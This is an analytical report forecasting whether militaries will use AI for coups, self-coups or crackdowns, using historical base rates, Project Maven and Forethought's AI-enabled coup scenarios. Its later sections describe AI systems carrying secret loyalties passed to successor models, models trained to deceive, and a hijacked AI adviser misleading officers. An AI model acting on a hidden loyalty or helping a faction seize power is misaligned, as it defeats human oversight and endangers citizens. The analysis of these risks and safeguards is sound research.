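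The timing suggests that patrons are not the main explanation for the difference in democratization. Since 1816, the less well-armed half of autocracies has democratized about twice as often as the better-armed half. Hariri and Wingender found that most of this difference arose before the Second World War and after 1989, and little of it during the Cold War. The results also held when Sen and colleagues left out any one decade, but this is a weaker check because the Cold War lasted more than four decades.

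Foreign patronage is a more serious rival explanation for coups. Soviet troops, rather than tanks, may have deterred coups in Eastern Europe, whose heavily mechanized armies count as evidence that tanks prevent them. Lawfare's *The Foreign Policy Essay* argues that changes in Western policy after the Cold War almost certainly helped reduce the share of leaders ousted by coups. Military regimes, which change leaders mostly by coup, made up 38% of autocracies between 1940 and 1990 but less than 10% later.

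The African study found that former French colonies had significantly fewer coups than the rest of sub-Saharan Africa. Since 2020, however, eight of the eleven successful coups listed earlier have been in former French colonies, several of which had recently acquired armed drones. French troops were stationed in Mali, Niger and Gabon when soldiers seized power there, but they didn't step in to restore the deposed presidents, although France had restored Gabon's president after a coup in 1964.

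## What the record implies for newly fielded military AI

The technologies compared so far were first used politically after a median of 16 years, or 24 to 36 years for weapons chosen without regard to politics. The best starting date for applying these figures to military AI is December 2017, when the US Defense Department's Project Maven began using software to pick out people and vehicles in drone video from the war against Islamic State. Some older weapons, such as the guns that defend warships against missiles, can fire without a human command, but they follow fixed rules and don't learn from data.

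### What armies have in service

Maven has since become the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It combines intelligence from many sources and speeds up the choice of targets. Albon (2024), in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, reported a five-year contract to extend it to thousands of users at five combatant commands. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported that it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. Between those months, the United States went to war with Iran, and the Pentagon's AI chief said that Maven had helped strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. The Pentagon is also giving Maven to the National Guard Bureau, whose troops can serve at home as well as abroad. Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, reported that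 the Marine Corps widened its access on 1 October.

| Kind of military AI | Early case | Age in years at end of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Targeting and decision support | Maven, 2017 | 9 |
| Drones that can find or follow targets | Libya, 2020 | 6 |
| Language models on classified networks | United States, about 2024 | 2 |

Language models are the newest of the three. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes the Pentagon's change of suppliers and its first use of frontier models tuned for military work.

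The first use of autonomous drones is harder to date. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites a 2021 report to the UN Security Council for one of the first documented cases of drones choosing targets without direct human control. The report described attacks in 2020 on troops retreating from Tripoli, but it did not establish that the drones were operating autonomously at the time. Russia's Lancet drones carry a computer that tracks targets, and the American Replicator programme aims to deploy thousands of autonomous drones. A person still picks the target for most such weapons, and the software keeps following it if jamming cuts the radio link.

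Few coup-prone states clearly have any of this technology. Libya, where rival governments dispute who rules, is the best-documented case. Türkiye, which had a coup attempt in 2016, makes the type of drone named in the UN report. Myanmar's junta depends on Chinese drones and Russian jets, according to YAC News' *Five years after the coup, Myanmar's resistance holds more than a third* (2026). There is no good evidence that those drones select their own targets. The juntas of the Sahel use Turkish drones controlled by human operators.

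Niger is a possible exception. Russian forces reportedly used one-way attack drones against mutineers there in August 2026. If the drones had tracking software, this could be the first political use of military AI, but nobody seems to have publicly identified the drone model.

### Which earlier technologies does AI resemble?

If Niger does not count and nobody has yet used military AI politically, then military AI has gone nine years without a political use, counting from Maven. The useful comparison is with earlier technologies that had also gone that long without one, and the table shows how many of them were used politically in the following ten years.

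| Reference class | Still unused after 9 years | First used in the next 10 | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The seven famous technologies | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| Weapons listed for the study of arms control | 13 | 2 | 15% |
| Communications (telegraph, radio, television, shutdowns) | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| Surveillance (internet monitoring, face recognition) | 1 | 1 | Too few to say |

The weapons row leaves out hypersonic vehicles and lasers, which are too young to have completed the period.

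The answer ranges from 15% to 67% depending on the class of technology chosen, and military AI doesn't fit neatly into any one class. An autonomous drone is a weapon, while a language model that drafts orders and advises staff officers is closer to a communications system. Maven is largely a surveillance tool, and surveillance had some of the shortest lags within individual countries, partly because security agencies could use it every day without waiting for a coup attempt.

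The forecasts below run to the end of 2036 and cover only AI systems that armed forces operate. A forecast about AI use by any security force would be about something that has already happened, because Chinese police were using face recognition, a form of AI, in Xinjiang by 2017.

### Four forecasts

The waiting-time model uses three inputs to calculate a yearly rate of political use of any kind, anywhere. The chance of at least one use in ten years is then 1 − *e*^(−10 × rate).

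| Case | Opportunities a year | In states with military AI | Someone uses it | Uses a year | Chance by end of 2036 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 2 | 5% | 10% | 0.01 | 10% |
| Middle | 5 | 10% | 20% | 0.10 | 63% |
| High | 10 | 25% | 40% | 1.00 | Over 99% |

The low case counts only coup attempts, at about the rate of the 2010s. The middle case assumes nearly three attempts a year and adds two self-coups. The high case adds about five large crackdowns on protest, which is a guess. Armed drones are the best guide to the second input. Three of the 19 coup attempts since 2020, or 16%, took place in countries with large armed drones. The share for military AI should start below 16% and may pass it by the 2030s, particularly if drone makers add the software to models that poor countries already buy.

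The high case looks too high. At its rate of one use a year, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing none in the past three years, although fewer states had the technology then and some uses may have gone unrecorded. The middle case may also be a little high, since armed drones have gone 25 years without a confirmed political use. Allowing for that and for the 15% from the weapons list, a documented political use by the end of 2036 is about as likely as not.

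**Use in a given country.** In January 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Mali a 60% chance of a successful coup before 2040, Syria 80%, Haiti 67% and Libya 60% (*Which of these nations will experience a successful coup d'etat before 2040?*). A 60% chance over fifteen years is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6% a year. Mali has had five successful coups since independence in 1960, a rate of nearly 8% a year, so the forecast is plausible.

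If half of attempts succeed, Mali should have an attempt in about 12% of years. If its army has military AI for 30% of the coming decade and someone uses it in a fifth of attempts, the average yearly chance of a coup attempt involving military AI is 0.12 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.7%, which comes to about 7% over ten years. On the same assumptions, a country with the recent worldwide average of one attempt per hundred years would have a ten-year chance of about 0.6%. Self-coups and crackdowns would raise both figures somewhat. The LSE student project *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup* concludes that the conditions behind coups can be measured but their exact timing can't, so a yearly rate is about as precise as such a forecast can be.

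Of the seven technologies, only radio had a decisive use within 19 years of fielding, or radio and tanks if Bangkok in 1932 counts. All seven are famous for political use, so the rate for new technologies in general is probably lower. For military AI, a 5% to 10% chance of a decisive use by 2036 seems fair.

**A higher coup rate.** At nearly three coup attempts a year, there would be about 27 in ten years, and chance alone would often move that total by five either way. If AI raised the rate by a fifth, nobody could distinguish the increase from chance. An increase of half, to about 40 attempts, would probably be detectable. The record gives little reason to expect one that large, because well-armed states have not had more coups than others, and those with more tanks had fewer. The probability that military AI will cause such an increase seems to be about 3%.

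All four forecasts assume that AI spreads and improves at roughly the pace of earlier weapons. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI that can do research could produce a century of technological progress in about a decade, while people and institutions keep working at their usual speed. In the waiting-time model, this faster progress would raise the share of states with the technology, and perhaps its usefulness, but not the number of coup attempts, which depends on politics.

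### The argument that AI removes the need for accomplices

A more serious challenge to these forecasts comes from *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research institute that studies the effects of advanced AI. They argue that plotters and rulers have always needed many people to cooperate, and that AI could remove that need. If they are right, base rates drawn from earlier technologies are too low for AI, because plotters and rulers still needed people to cooperate when they used those technologies.

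Their argument concerns AI that surpasses top human experts at tasks such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can also control robots able to replace soldiers. In April 2025 they said this was far beyond what existed. AI has improved a great deal since, especially at hacking and research, but no army has robots that can do an infantryman's whole job. They think AI that reached the level they describe would create three risks.

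AI systems could be openly loyal to one leader. A head of state is usually commander-in-chief, so he can argue that military robots should obey him. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army buys robots in a hurry during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which takes priority, so they carry out some illegal orders. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said it might even be legal in the United States to program robots to follow the president's instructions, although it would go against the intention of the Constitution.

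The record supports the premise that soldiers sometimes refuse orders that machines built to obey would carry out. In Seoul in 2024, the commander of the special forces did not follow an order to drag lawmakers out of parliament, and in 2011 two Libyan pilots flew to Malta rather than bomb Benghazi as ordered.

The second risk is a hidden loyalty. The head of an AI company might have its systems make their successors secretly loyal to him, and each generation would pass the loyalty on until it reached systems that armies buy. By then, Forethought argues, it might be too late for military inspectors to find it, particularly if the company understood AI much better than they did. In 2025 researchers could already train models to deceive users about their intentions, but the deception was crude and easy to detect.

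There is almost no precedent for an arms manufacturer using its own products to seize power. Davidson told AXRP he knew of none. He said this was because the weapons needed soldiers to use them and armies bought from several companies, which would all have had to collude. AI could weaken both protections. The closest parallel is probably Chun Doo-hwan, whose job in 1979 was to watch South Korea's army for disloyalty, and who used that position to take control of it.

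The third risk is that a few people get exclusive access to the most capable AI. As costs rise, only a handful of companies can afford to build it, and once AI does the research, a few executives or officials may be able to use the best systems without anyone else knowing what those systems can do. Those people could then out-plan their opponents, break into military systems or design new weapons in secret.

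In one scenario, most of an army's officers rely on the same AI adviser. Plotters take control of it and use it to tell all these officers at once that the coup has broad support. This would be a new way of "making a fact". If the officers all know that the others consult the same adviser, the message comes close to being common knowledge. But they could still telephone one another, as the Spanish king's staff telephoned the generals in 1981.

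### How many people would still be needed?

In The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson describes a sharp change when AI fully replaces people. Until then, he says, a leader must still rely on the humans who work with the machines. A calculation suggests that much of the change could come sooner. It assumes that each person who knows an operation's purpose has a 2% chance of refusing or raising the alarm, the same invented figure used earlier for aircrews. If 500 people must know the purpose, the chance that nobody refuses or raises the alarm is about 1 in 24,000. If machines replace 90% of them, leaving 50 people, it is 36%. With five people left, it is 90%.

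In practice, soldiers don't decide independently whether to refuse orders, and many soldiers in past coups thought they were on an exercise. Even so, automating only some of an army's jobs could leave its officers with fewer people to persuade.

Plotters also would not need most of the army's machines. In the AXRP interview, Davidson suggested that a tenth could be enough if the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis. This matches past coups fairly well. The Greek colonels won with the units around Athens, and the rest of the army did not resist on the day of the coup.

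Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at around 10% over thirty years, compared with perhaps 2% from existing political trends alone, according to The Cognitive Revolution. That is a fivefold rise, from about 0.07% a year to 0.35%. He called the 10% figure "very made up" when he gave it to AXRP. His reasoning there supposed two uncertain steps with a 40% chance each, which gives 16%, and he wondered whether the answer should be higher because either a company or a president might try. The estimate therefore depends on judgement about AI and very little on how often coups happened in the past, which is reasonable if the past is a poor guide but makes the estimate hard to check.

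### Slow purchases and maintenance crews

One reply is that armed forces buy new technology slowly. Project Maven seems to support this. Demarest (2022), in *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*, reported a delay five years after the project was first used. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary finally ordered officials to make it a formal, permanently funded programme by the end of the fiscal year. The Pentagon also lacks secure computing power because it can't train models on classified data in commercial data centres.

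War can speed up the adoption of military technology. Maven's users doubled within months of the war with Iran, and earlier weapons also spread quickly in wartime, as armoured cars did in Russia after 1914. Slow procurement is therefore a fair reason to expect little adoption of military AI in a peaceful decade, but not during a war, when Forethought thinks checks on loyalty would also be weakest.

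Davidson himself also noted that one company might find it very hard to control all of a modern army's AI systems. There would be hundreds of them running hundreds of kinds of equipment, with contractors reviewing the designs and security staff looking for foreign interference. This difficulty counts mainly against the hidden-loyalty premise, since a head of state could openly demand obedience from each system.

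The best-supported reply is that AI forces still need people. Even large remote-controlled drones need many people on the ground. Maven has given 100,000 people a new tool, but the military still needs those people. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that AI depends on good data and clear judgement, which business institutions supply but war disrupts, so automation makes the human side of war more important. Conditions in a coup would be even worse, because the most important facts are which units are loyal and whether the ruler is alive, and plotters and rulers both lie about them. A false message could mislead software just as one misled the Moroccan fighter pilots in 1972.

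Forethought replies that robots will eventually do the maintenance too. It cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. That may happen, but the factories, spare parts and repair shops would have to come first, and other people would see them being built. For the next ten years, the need for people looks like the best reason to keep using the old base rates.

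### Incumbents and gradual consolidation

Critics can also reply that AI will help rulers more than plotters. The shorter lags for rulers and the lack of any clear link between advanced arms and coups both support this. A ruler with obedient machines would have fewer officers to fear. AI could therefore make coups against rulers rarer and self-coups more common.

This weakens the argument less than it seems to, because Forethought's open-loyalty premise is mostly about incumbents. Davidson thinks the risk is greatest in countries that are already fairly autocratic, such as China and Russia, because their leaders start in such a strong position. He also thinks mature democracies face much less risk from their generals than from their presidents. The disagreement is partly about the word "coup". An autocrat who automates his army may never need to break another law, so a count of coups would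 not include his case.

The same goes for leaders who dismantle checks on their power one at a time. Davidson gives Venezuela and Hungary as examples, and he thinks 2025-level AI could already help such leaders watch opponents and censor the internet. Forecasters also seem to consider gradual change more likely than open illegality. *Prediction markets & many experts think authoritarian capture of the US looks distinctly possible*, an online post, collected forecasts as of 8 October 2025. Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that the United States would not be a democracy by 2030, and a 3% chance that President Trump would hold power beyond 2028. The two questions have different deadlines and loosely worded criteria, so their forecasts can be compared only roughly.

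Gradual consolidation seems the likelier route for the next decade, because it needs only surveillance and office software that governments can already buy. It would also make later safeguards harder to adopt. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a slow version of this inside armed forces, in which competition leads commanders to replace human operators with AI until nobody can follow what the systems are doing. It also raises the question of whether such systems would allow the kind of human disobedience that has helped prevent nuclear war.

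These replies barely change the forecast of any political use, but they matter more for the forecast of decisive use. Suppose there is a 20% chance that by 2036 some army has forces that would let a few dozen people hold a capital. If decisive use is 30% likely with such forces and 7% likely without them, the total probability is 0.8 × 7% + 0.2 × 30%, or about 12%. With a 50% chance of such forces, it would be about 19%. Most of the disagreement between Forethought and its critics is about how likely such forces are.

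### Rules, audits and shared control

Forethought recommends that AI systems follow the law and refuse to help anyone insert a hidden loyalty into another system. Independent auditors should be able to examine a model's internal workings, its training data and the code that produced it. Developers should log how people use the most powerful systems and divide the work of training them among separate teams. Armies should also test their systems against a wide range of political crises before fielding them.

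An army could share control of autonomous weapons by putting small groups of them under different officers, so that a general could command them only through human subordinates. Or it could require several people to approve orders to a large group, and possibly let a court veto those orders. Forethought also suggests emergency off-switches that don't depend on the AI and, more tentatively, a ban on using autonomous weapons against a country's own citizens.

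A rule requiring military AI to follow the law would work best where the law is clear. In Seoul, parliament's vote obliged the president to lift martial law, and an AI system could in principle have recognised that. The rule would work less well in a case like Burundi in 2015, when two generals each claimed to speak for the state. Soldiers settle such disputes partly by guessing who will win, and nobody has a good alternative for AI systems. Forethought warns that if the systems deferred to a court or committee, the members of that body could stage a coup themselves.

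Dispersing control has a mixed record. De Bruin found that rival armed forces helped rulers defeat coup attempts but did not deter them. Rulers who split up their armies also risk retaliation, and *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) builds on research suggesting that timing is essential to avoiding it. This is a reason to divide control of military AI early, before any commander has a large autonomous force to lose.

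However, rival forces worked mainly because their soldiers had their own reasons to resist, which two drone units running the same model would lack. Both units would also share any hidden loyalty or security flaw in the model. Forethought therefore wants armies to use several suppliers that rely on AI from different developers. The Pentagon has recently moved in the opposite direction with its data software. Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to the official quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026).

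Official rules mostly deal with other dangers. The main American directive on autonomous weapons, last updated in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but sets no limit on how many such weapons one person may command. The European Union's AI Act exempts military systems. Outsiders may also be learning less about American practice. After the Pentagon renamed its AI office in 2026, experts urged it to publish as much as it used to (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

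Forethought hoped that AI suppliers' terms of service would restrain governments, because a government can't change them alone. That hope was tested when the Pentagon told its officials in January 2026 to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government began replacing it with other suppliers.
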